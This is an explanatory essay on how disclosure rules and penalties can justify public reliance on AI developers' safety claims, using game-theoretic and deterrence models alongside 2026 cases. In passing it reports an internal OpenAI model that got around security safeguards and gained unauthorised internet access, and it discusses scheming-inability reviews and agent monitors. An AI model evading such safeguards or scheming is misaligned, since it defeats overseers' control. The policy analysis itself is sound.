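# Mandatory disclosure and penalties as a basis for public trust in AI safety claims that outsiders cannot verify

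## What it means to trust a safety claim that outsiders cannot check

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer about what its system can do, how risky it is, or what protections surround it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make many such claims in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and in safety frameworks, which set out how a company assesses and manages severe risks. A bank may rely on these claims when it licenses a model, an insurer when it writes a policy, and a legislature when it decides that a release needs no intervention, but hardly anyone involved can check them.

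One remedy is for the state to write explicit rules, require developers to disclose what they do, and punish false statements and broken commitments. If the penalties for lying are severe enough, outsiders can rely on a developer without knowing anything about its character or motives.

The argument involves three parties. The developer makes the claim. The regulator is a public body that can demand information and impose penalties. The public is everyone else with something at stake, including people who never use the product but would suffer if the claim were false.

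### What the developer knows and the others do not

A developer is much better placed than outsiders to check its own safety claims. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that AI companies have and people seeking evidence from them tend to lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of how the system behaves in use, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running analyses. Debate usually centres on the model and the data, although neither settles how a system behaves. Documentation reveals design decisions that outsiders could hardly infer, which is also why companies keep it confidential. Expertise, computing power and infrastructure get less attention, but a regulator who received a complete copy of a frontier model and had no staff or machines to test it would learn very little.

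The developer also produces much of the evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI design the tests, interpret the results and shape the outside scrutiny. A developer also benefits when people believe its claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a structural conflict of interest in which a company pursues capability, speed and market position while judging whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. The material the company then publishes rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

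Developers may be honest, but outsiders have trouble telling, because an honest developer has the same private knowledge and the same stake in a reassuring answer as a dishonest one. The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains why the two are hard to tell apart in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, where she says that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a deception that everyone can see through fails.

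The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found few external assessments of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks. Most frameworks were new, public information was scarce, and no standardised external audits existed. Policymakers also had little information about how developers test and monitor their systems. The report cites a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A published promise is therefore weak evidence that the company keeps it.

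### Procedures, protections and capabilities

Some safety claims are much easier to check than others, given the right access.

A procedure claim concerns something the developer did, such as running certain tests or giving an outside group access before release. Such events leave evidence with people outside the company. For example, OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, after SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had tested it, so anyone who doubts that the testing happened can ask SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates its access to October 26, its preliminary findings to October 30, and its final report to November 13.

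A procedure claim such as "we evaluated the model" can be true and still prove little about safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI had evaluated the model before deployment, but the model failed in new ways that those evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access.

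A protection claim concerns the safeguards around a system, such as "we monitor our agents." Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported one such claim about the AI agents that write code inside OpenAI. An automated monitor reviews each agent's tool use and internal reasoning after a session ends, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI said that it used the monitor across its standard internal deployments. An inspector with access could confirm that the monitor exists and count the deployments it covers, but a newspaper reader cannot even tell which deployments are standard. Whether the monitor would catch a misbehaving agent is harder to check, because somebody has to try to get past it.

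SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that a working safeguard can hide a weakness in the model itself. The testers gave the model biology requests about evading screening that it should refuse. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. But OpenAI had also supplied an early version without the separate classifiers that guard against biological misuse, and that version rarely refused, so the model's own training was adding little protection on these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every time. A customer testing versions with the production safeguards would have seen only refusals and would not have noticed the problem.

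A capability claim concerns what a model can do, and the most reassuring kind is that the model cannot do a particular thing. OpenAI made such a claim at the same launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra's sister model, below "High" for AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to speed up the development of further AI. Capability means what a system can do when someone makes a competent effort to elicit it, so a claim of inability covers every competent effort, including those nobody has thought of yet. A single success would refute the claim, but even a hundred failed attempts would not prove it, and the developer may well have chosen which attempts to make. Claims about risk have the same problem, since "the risk is low" usually rests on some mixture of what the model can't do and what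 the safeguards would stop.

Outside experts face the same problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. It concludes that external review can be only as useful as the information, structure and access the developer provides. Reviewers must learn from the developer what it claims, which decision the claim supports, what setting it applies to and what evidence lies behind it.

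In practice, readers encounter all of these claims together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations, safeguards and capability ratings in one document. A reader who confirms that a test took place can easily become more confident in the rating than the test justifies.

### Trust, assurance and well-placed reliance

The everyday word "trust" covers two attitudes, and the case for penalties needs only one of them. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines trust as a bias towards judging a partner favourably on incomplete information, and assurance as the belief that the partner's incentives will lead them to cooperate. A taxi passenger may have no opinion of the driver's honesty and still expect a correct fare, because the meter is running and the licensing office takes complaints.

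The Yamagishis surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans reported more trust in people in general, while the Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations in which commitment assures cooperation. This fits the idea that people can have plenty of assurance without much general trust. The survey is a single, three-decade-old questionnaire about ordinary social life, but the distinction between assurance and trust would be just as useful without it.

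The political theorist Russell Hardin made incentives part of the definition of trust. On his "encapsulated interest" account, one person trusts another because the other values their continuing relationship and so has a selfish reason to look after the truster's interests (Hardin 2002, quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust). This works best among people who know each other. Hardin (2004) observed that sanctions and moral commitment together keep people cooperating in a small, close society, but that a society too large for everyone to know everyone probably needs regulation as well. A frontier developer and the public are strangers in this sense, so the legal penalty replaces the wish to stay on good terms as the developer's reason to look after the public's interests.

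Many philosophers would object that none of this deserves the name of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* tests Hardin's account on a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They can count on decent treatment, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why they were getting it. So the account seems to describe mere reliability. For someone deciding whether to act on a safety claim, that is less damaging than it sounds, since such a person needs the claim to be true and can do without the developer's goodwill. The objection does have a practical side, though. Good behaviour that depends on a penalty stops wherever the penalty stops, and a developer who is honest about what the law covers may be careless about everything else. (Whether penalties raise or lower the trust that people feel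 is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

O'Neill argues that trust is worth having only when it is well placed, so increasing the amount of trust is the wrong aim. Her example of too much trust is the savings that people handed to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she said in another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* Opinion polls do not measure whether trust is well placed, because people often distrust the trustworthy and believe the untrustworthy. In her view, systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use, though a system can do one without the other.

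Warranted trust is reliance that the available evidence and incentives justify, regardless of how people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something that is in fact trustworthy. Outsiders can aim only for justified trust, so their trust will sometimes be misplaced.

### When relying is worth the risk

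*Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s by the sociologist James Coleman, addresses how good the evidence must be to justify trust. Coleman treats trust as a bet, and whether the bet is sensible depends on the possible gain, the possible loss, and the chance of winning. In his example, a Norwegian shipowner telephones the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because a shipyard in Amsterdam won't release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager at Hambros makes such a bet when he arranges the payment within minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork.

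For a safety claim, let *b* be the benefit of relying on it when it is true, *L* the loss from relying on it when it is false, and *t* the probability that it is true. Relying then brings, on average, *t* × *b* − (1 − *t*) × *L*. Not relying brings zero. Relying is worthwhile when *t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than *L*/*b*, which is Coleman's rule, and a little rearrangement turns this into a threshold:

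*t* > *L*/(*b* + *L*)

If relying on a claim brings a gain of *b* = 1 when the claim is true and a loss of *L* = 9 when it is false, the claim must be more than 90 per cent likely to be true for reliance to bring a gain on average. The threshold is therefore 0.9. Someone who relies on a claim that is 80 per cent likely to be true loses 1 on average (0.8 − 1.8), even though the claim is probably true. At 95 per cent, the same person gains 0.5 on average. If the loss rises to 99, the threshold rises to 0.99.

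The formula assumes that a person is not especially averse to risk and that gain and loss fit on one scale. The second assumption is doubtful for a catastrophe. Coleman adds that the probability is often the least known of the three quantities, though with frontier AI the loss may be just as poorly known. The stakes also differ from person to person. A programmer who wants help with a website risks little, while someone who never uses the model gets a small *b* or none and may still bear a share of *L*. Unlike Hambros, much of the public has no choice about taking the risk.

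The threshold also determines how much a penalty has to achieve. Suppose that of every hundred claims that a certain safeguard works, 80 are true and 20 are false, and that outsiders cannot tell which. Then *t* is 0.8, too low for someone whose threshold is 0.9. If the state threatens to punish false claims and developers withdraw 15 of the 20 false ones, 80 of the remaining 85 are true, and *t* rises to 0.94. If developers repair the 15 safeguards instead, *t* rises to 0.95. But if they withdraw only 10 false claims, *t* rises only to 0.89, which is still too low to justify that person's reliance.

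### The chain from rule to trust

Outsiders could also raise *t* by verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combines disclosure with independent checks of safety claims. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had gone further in one respect by putting the burden on companies to prove that their systems perform as claimed. It discussed independent certification and government licensing as ways to do this, and the worry that licensing would protect established firms from new competitors. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit, the highest of which would let auditors rule out material deception by the company. In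 January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Penalties would spare outsiders some of this work, because nobody has to confirm every claim if developers expect someone to catch enough of the false ones. The regulator then stands between developer and public much as Hambros stood between the shipowner and the Amsterdam bank that paid the yard. But Hambros was a guarantor and would have owed the bank £200,000 if the shipowner had defaulted, whereas a fine paid to the state does not compensate the people who relied on a false claim. The fine helps them only if the developer, expecting it, acts differently beforehand.

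For that to happen, six things have to hold in order. The claim "we monitor our agents" can serve as the example.

1. Explicit rule. A legislature requires developers to keep their published monitoring commitments and forbids false statements about them. The wording may be too vague for anyone to identify a breach, or it may miss the danger that people care about.
2. Disclosure. The developer publishes its monitoring policy or sends it to the regulator. What it discloses may be true and useless.
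3. Detection. An inspector, an employee or a journalist finds out that the monitoring does not match the policy. Or nobody does.
4. Penalty. The regulator makes the violation cost more than it gained. It may lack the power or the will, or it may punish a developer who kept the rule.
5. Compliance. Developers see this coming and monitor their agents as promised, because cheating doesn't pay. They may also misjudge the odds, or satisfy the letter of the rule while some agents go unwatched.
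6. Warranted trust. Outsiders know enough about the other five links to put *t* above their own threshold. They may not know enough, or their possible loss may be so large that no realistic penalty lifts *t* that far.

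## How an enforced rule makes cooperation pay among rival developers

A penalty changes what a developer can expect to gain from cutting corners, but that gain also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend three more months testing a model before release. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and both are less likely to suffer an accident that discredits the whole industry. But a company that waits alone loses customers and investors to the one that releases first. So if each doubts that the other will wait, both may release early, even if neither is greedy or reckless.

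In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a similar trap among people who live without a government. Some enjoy conquest. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they attack first because somebody more aggressive may otherwise grow strong enough to overrun them. Hobbes called this motive "diffidence", meaning distrust.

Promises alone don't get rival developers out of the trap. When two people agree to do something later, whoever goes first "has no assurance the other will perform after", and Hobbes concluded that without a government any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. If some power can force both of them to perform, the suspicion stops being reasonable and the agreement holds. He added that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their word. In his argument, punishment deters cheats and also reassures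 people who would keep their word if they were sure everyone else would.

### A game with two developers

A small game shows how much reassurance a given penalty buys. Two developers each decide whether to comply with a safety rule or cut corners. If both comply, each gets 3. If both cut corners, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and both run the risk of an accident. If only one cuts corners, that developer gets 4 and the careful one gets −1. The state then subtracts an expected penalty, *S*, from anyone who cuts corners. (*S* depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it, but a single number will do here.) One developer's payoffs are then:

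| | Rival complies | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3 | −1 |
| **Cut corners** | 4 − *S* | 1 − *S* |

With no penalty, a developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 1 instead of −1 against a careless one. This remains true for any penalty *S* below 1. When *S* is 0.5, for instance, cutting corners brings 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one, so the penalty costs developers money without changing what they do. When *S* is above 2, a developer always does better by complying. At *S* = 2.5, cutting corners brings 1.5 against a careful rival and −1.5 against a careless one, compared with 3 and −1 for complying.

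Between 1 and 2, the right choice depends on the rival. Let *r* be the developer's confidence that the rival will comply. On average, complying brings 3*r* − (1 − *r*), or 4*r* − 1. Cutting corners brings *r*(4 − *S*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *S*), or 3*r* + 1 − *S*. Complying is therefore better when

*r* > 2 − *S*

At *S* = 1.1, a developer should comply only if it is more than 90 per cent confident in its rival. At 1.5 it needs more than 50 per cent confidence, and at 1.9 just over 10 per cent. Enforcement makes cooperation possible under uncertainty because each developer needs much less confidence in its rival to comply, even if it knows no more about that rival than before.

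A penalty in this middle range can also leave developers worse off without making the public any safer. At *S* = 1.5, if each developer expects the other to cut corners, both do, and each gets −0.5 instead of the 1 it would have got with no law.

Compliance is harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose that one careless competitor is enough to leave a careful developer with a payoff of −1, and that a developer has five rivals and is 90 per cent confident that each will comply, independently of the others. It is then only 59 per cent confident that all five will comply. That is enough for it to comply at *S* = 1.5 but not at *S* = 1.3, where it needs more than 70 per cent.

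The result also depends on the payoffs. In the table, a developer gains 1 by cutting corners when its rival is careful and 2 when its rival is careless. Suppose a lone corner-cutter instead got 6, because the first company to release takes most of the market. At *S* = 2.5, a developer would then do better to cut corners if its rival were careful (3.5 rather than 3) and to comply if its rival were careless (−1 rather than −1.5), so confidence in the rival would be a reason to cheat. The state would need an *S* above 3 to make complying the better choice in every case. Reassurance therefore works best when releasing first brings only a modest advantage.

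### A pledge that depended on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented how doubt about rivals can weaken a safety commitment. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep risk acceptable. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

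Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, attributes the change from that promise to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

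Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore weakened the commitment based on what it expected rivals to do, much as a developer in the game cuts corners when *r* is too low.

The company did keep some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. But it warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply. (It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which is a good deal weaker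 than a promise.)

In the game without penalties, a purely selfish player would cut corners even against a careful rival, but Anthropic promises to be careful if the others are. If it means this, it behaves as though it already faced a penalty *S* between 1 and 2, made up of conscience, reputation and the opinions of its staff. Outsiders can't measure that private penalty and rivals may doubt that it exists, whereas a legal penalty is at least public.

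Anthropic had reasons for the change besides competition. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research institute RAND, which had described its own most demanding security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". A penalty on rivals would not have clarified the thresholds or made that standard achievable. A company explaining why it gave up a burdensome promise also has a strong incentive to blame its competitors. Still, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive had given *TIME* the same explanation, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense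 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### What explicit rules add to penalties

An explicit rule gives every developer the same definition of defection, meaning an advantage gained by breaking a rule that others rely on. Without one, a developer can hardly say what it is confident its rival will do. A regulator could in principle punish "carelessness" without defining it, but one company may consider two weeks of testing careful while another considers it reckless, and each may then think the other is cheating. Anthropic notes in its policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

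A public rule also coordinates expectations. When *S* lies between 1 and 2, it is stable for both developers to comply and also for both to cut corners, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. To comply, each has to believe that its rival will comply and that the rival expects the same of it. A published rule with a published penalty supports these beliefs better than private assurances do, because each developer knows that the other has read it and faces the same sanction. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes shared safety standards for similar reasons: a company that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas under common rules each company would know what its rivals have to do.

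Finally, a law is a commitment that no single company can drop. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Most of these revisions were small, and some strengthened outside review, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the policy has to consider that it may change again.

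People close to the company disagreed about how firmly the old policy had bound it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the February change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had given up its freedom to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. A statute would have largely avoided this dispute, because a company can't repeal a law by publishing a new policy, although it could still lobby for repeal and the regulator might stop enforcing the law.

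In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for abandoning its hard commitments openly, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking them later. That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's character, but the openness would not help a rival that had counted on Anthropic to pause.

### Rivals beyond reach and rules that miss

Hobbes wanted a power that could compel people "equally", and the game shows why equal enforcement matters. Suppose the penalty applies to one developer but not to its rival, which works abroad, beyond the regulator's reach. The rival cuts corners. If the penalty *S* is 1.5, the domestic developer does too, because it gets −0.5 by cutting corners and −1 by complying, and the law produces fines but no extra safety. If *S* is 3, the domestic developer complies and gets −1 while its rival gets 4. One developer is then careful instead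 of none, though it may fall behind and eventually matter less.

Hobbes saw that governments have no common power above them, and he compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought this tolerable because rulers in that posture still protect their subjects' work. His reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI accident whose damage crosses borders.

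In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly divides the problem into what one company can do alone, what needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and what needs agreement with authoritarian governments. He expects some of these steps to be much harder than others and warns that verifying compliance across borders will be difficult. He also argues that coordinated slowing could gain time without giving up America's lead. If the foreign rival is far enough behind, domestic developers lose much less by complying than the −1 in the table, and a national law can do a lot of good before anyone signs a treaty. This becomes less true as the gap closes.

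A rule can also apply to every developer but penalize the wrong conduct. Suppose the law penalizes failure to file a risk assessment, while the danger comes from rushed testing. A developer can then file the assessment and rush the tests. If filing reduces its payoff by 0.2, it gets 3.8 against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful (or 2.8 if the careful developer also has to file). Raising *S* to 10 or 100 would make no difference, because the penalty doesn't apply to rushed testing.

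Well-meant rules can make things worse. Anthropic originally required itself to carry out a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic could make this correction by itself, but if a statute had set the three-month interval, developers would have had to follow it until the legislature changed it. Making a rule hard to change reassures rivals, but it also makes any errors in the rule last longer.

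### Cooperation without a state

Hobbes himself gave one reason to keep agreements that doesn't require a regulator. He imagined a "fool" who breaks his word whenever he gains by it. Hobbes replied that nobody can survive alone, and that people who band together for protection will not knowingly accept someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. The fool may get away with it for a while, but only because other people make mistakes, and he can't sensibly rely on that.

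The modern version of this reply is the theory of repeated games. Suppose the two developers meet again with every new generation of models and face no legal penalty. Each complies until the other cuts corners, then cuts corners forever. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one, including the chance that there will be a next round. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cutting corners brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is worth more when *w* is greater than 1/3, so moderately patient rivals can sustain cooperation by themselves.

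That threshold assumes that the rival notices the cheating at once. If noticing takes two rounds, the cheat collects 4 twice and *w* must exceed 0.58, and if it takes four rounds, *w* must exceed 0.76. Even patient developers may both end up cutting corners, since neither gains by being careful alone.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when a developer expects the game to end. Hobbes's fool finds cheating most attractive when the prize would let him ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes answered that nobody can reasonably count on winning such a prize, but a frontier developer might disagree. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A company that believes one more generation could put it permanently ahead has little reason to care about later rounds, so the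 threat of losing its rivals' cooperation would do little to deter it.

In the repeated game, developers punish a cheat by cutting corners themselves. This may be effective, but it exposes the public to more of the danger that the rule was meant to reduce. A fine punishes the cheat without making anyone else's models less safe.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without a central authority. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule, dating from 1517, that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined villagers who exceeded their quota, and he kept half of each fine. The villagers had made the rules and arranged the enforcement themselves.

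Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. It was clear who belonged, and the people subject to the rules could help change them. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves, and sanctions began small and grew with repeated offences. Outside authorities left the users free to organise.

Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and their staff understand the technology better than most officials do. But it is much harder to detect a skipped safety test than to count cows on a mountain. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is an attempt to provide the missing monitoring. These outsiders would have employee-like access and check whether a company keeps its commitments. He also notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government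 support, so even self-government among developers may have to start with the state's permission.

The biggest difference is who suffers. When villagers overgraze a pasture, their own cows go hungry, so they have a strong reason to set the limit in the right place. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the developers' agreement, so the companies might cooperate well with one another on a standard that is far too low for everyone else.

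Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic also pulls others into a faster race for capability, and that its idea of the highest standard is still woefully inadequate.

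Companies sometimes slow down on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened.

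For short delays, then, the −1 in the table may be too low. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and Anthropic was better placed to wait than most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A six-week delay by a leading company doesn't show whether a company in third place would accept a delay of six months.

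Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes combining the two approaches through supervised self-regulation, modeled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves under government oversight. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by a government agency, and the body could require expert testing before release. Mark accepts that the companies might come to control the body, but considers this a risk of every form of regulation, including the present one. Unlike a purely voluntary agreement, the proposal would at least give a careful developer some assurance that its rivals had to run the same tests.

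## How large a penalty must be when violations may go undetected

In the game between two developers, the expected penalty *S* was a single number. Under a real law, a developer that cuts corners pays a fine only if somebody finds out. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk, in which people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

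Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *p* the detection probability, meaning the chance that the regulator finds the violation and imposes the fine. Breaking the rule then brings *G* − *p* × *F* on average, and keeping it brings zero. The fine deters only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose skipping three months of tests is worth $100 million to a developer. If the regulator catches every violation, any fine above $100 million is enough. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed $1 billion, and if it catches one in a hundred, $10 billion. A gain of $100 million is a reasonable assumption, since a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in that much every day. A regulator that only confiscates the profit from a violation sets the fine *F* equal to the gain *G*, so cheating still pays on average unless the regulator catches everyone.

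*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to India's data protection law. The firm in its example saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying. If it has a data breach and is penalised, it loses 3.5 billion rupees, made up of the maximum fine of 2.5 billion and 1 billion in damage to its reputation. Complying is the better choice if the chance of a breach that leads to a penalty is above about 3 per cent, so deterrence depends mostly on whether the regulator has enough staff to detect violations. But the firm in this example saves only a modest compliance cost, whereas a frontier AI developer that skips a test may gain a lead over its rivals, in which case the size of the fine matters as well.

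Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so combining a small *p* with a very large *F* saves money. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely while catching few offenders. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the best policy in his model is to set *p* close to zero and make the fine high enough to compensate.

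Becker also reported a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this is true of people who like risk. They are deterred less by a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion than by a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, although the average loss is the same. Some frontier AI developers may like risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the industry as young, with many venture-backed startups and a tendency towards overconfidence. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of *p*, which may be too low if the founder is overconfident.

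### When honest developers pay too

Regulators also punish people who have done nothing wrong. One might read a promise to "monitor our agents" more broadly than the developer meant it, or mistake a safeguard that failed for a safeguard that never existed. Let *q* be the false sanction rate, the chance that a developer who keeps the rule pays the fine anyway. An honest developer then expects to lose *q* × *F*, while a cheat still expects *G* − *p* × *F*. Honesty is the better choice only if

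(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive an equivalent condition and credit the underlying point to the economist Png. Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence because a developer that may have to pay anyway has less to lose by cheating. With *G* at $100 million, the figures are:

| Chance of fining a cheat (*p*) | Chance of fining an honest developer (*q*) | Fine must exceed | Honest developer expects to lose |
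|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | $400 million | nothing |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | $500 million | $25 million |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | $10 billion | $500 million |

If a regulator catches 6 per cent of cheats and never fines honest developers, a fine of about $1.7 billion is enough to deter cheating. If it also fines 5 per cent of honest developers, the fine must be $10 billion, and an honest company then expects to lose five times what a cheat would gain. This is the main problem with simply raising the fine. A bigger fine restores deterrence as long as the regulator is more likely to fine a cheat than an honest developer (*p* > *q*), but the cost to honest developers rises in proportion to the fine.

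The regulator can't solve this problem by accepting weaker evidence either, because it would catch more cheats but also fine more honest developers. Say that *p*, the chance of fining a cheat, rises from 0.25 to 0.35, while *q*, the chance of fining an honest developer, rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The difference between them shrinks, so the minimum fine rises from $500 million to $667 million, and an honest developer's expected loss rises from $25 million to $133 million. Better evidence, such as reliable logs or a test that two laboratories can repeat, can raise *p* and lower *q* at the same time.

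Honest developers will also change their behaviour to avoid mistaken fines. Polinsky and Shavell explain that people often take more than the required precautions when an enforcer may misjudge how careful they were. AI developers could respond by doing more safety testing, which the public might welcome, or by adding lawyers and paperwork, which would help nobody. Some firms may leave the market.

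*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) works out how an authority should balance the chance of detection against the size of the penalty. The model concerns people who game an automated classifier, and it assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on how much cheaters gain, so when the gain doubles, the authority should double the chance of detection and keep the penalty the same. A private company that ignores the harm to the wrongly accused would choose the harshest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible.

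A harsher penalty can also reduce *p* directly. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. If a regulator doubles a fine from $1 billion to $2 billion, and reluctant officials then impose it in 4 per cent of cases instead of 10, the expected penalty falls from $100 million to $80 million.

### When the fine cannot go high enough

Many laws cap their fines, and political determination after a violation can't raise a fine above the cap. A cap of $50 million can't deter a violation worth $100 million, even if the regulator catches every cheat and never makes a mistake. With a cap of $1 billion, *p* must exceed *q* by more than 0.1 to deter the same violation.

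A developer's ability to pay also caps the effective penalty. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they may cause. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may spend too little on running the plant safely. Similarly, a developer that can pay at most $2 billion will treat a $10 billion fine as a $2 billion one. In the last row of the table, that makes the deterrent worth $20 million against a gain of $100 million.

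Shavell found that the problem is less severe when the law punishes only those who fail to take proper care, and this favours explicit rules. For example, a developer might have $1 billion in assets and a model that could cause $10 billion in damage. A $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. If the developer must pay for any accident, the safeguard saves it only $20 million on average (2 per cent of its $1 billion), so it won't buy it. If the developer must pay only when it lacked the safeguard, buying it saves $50 million on average (5 per cent of $1 billion), so it will.

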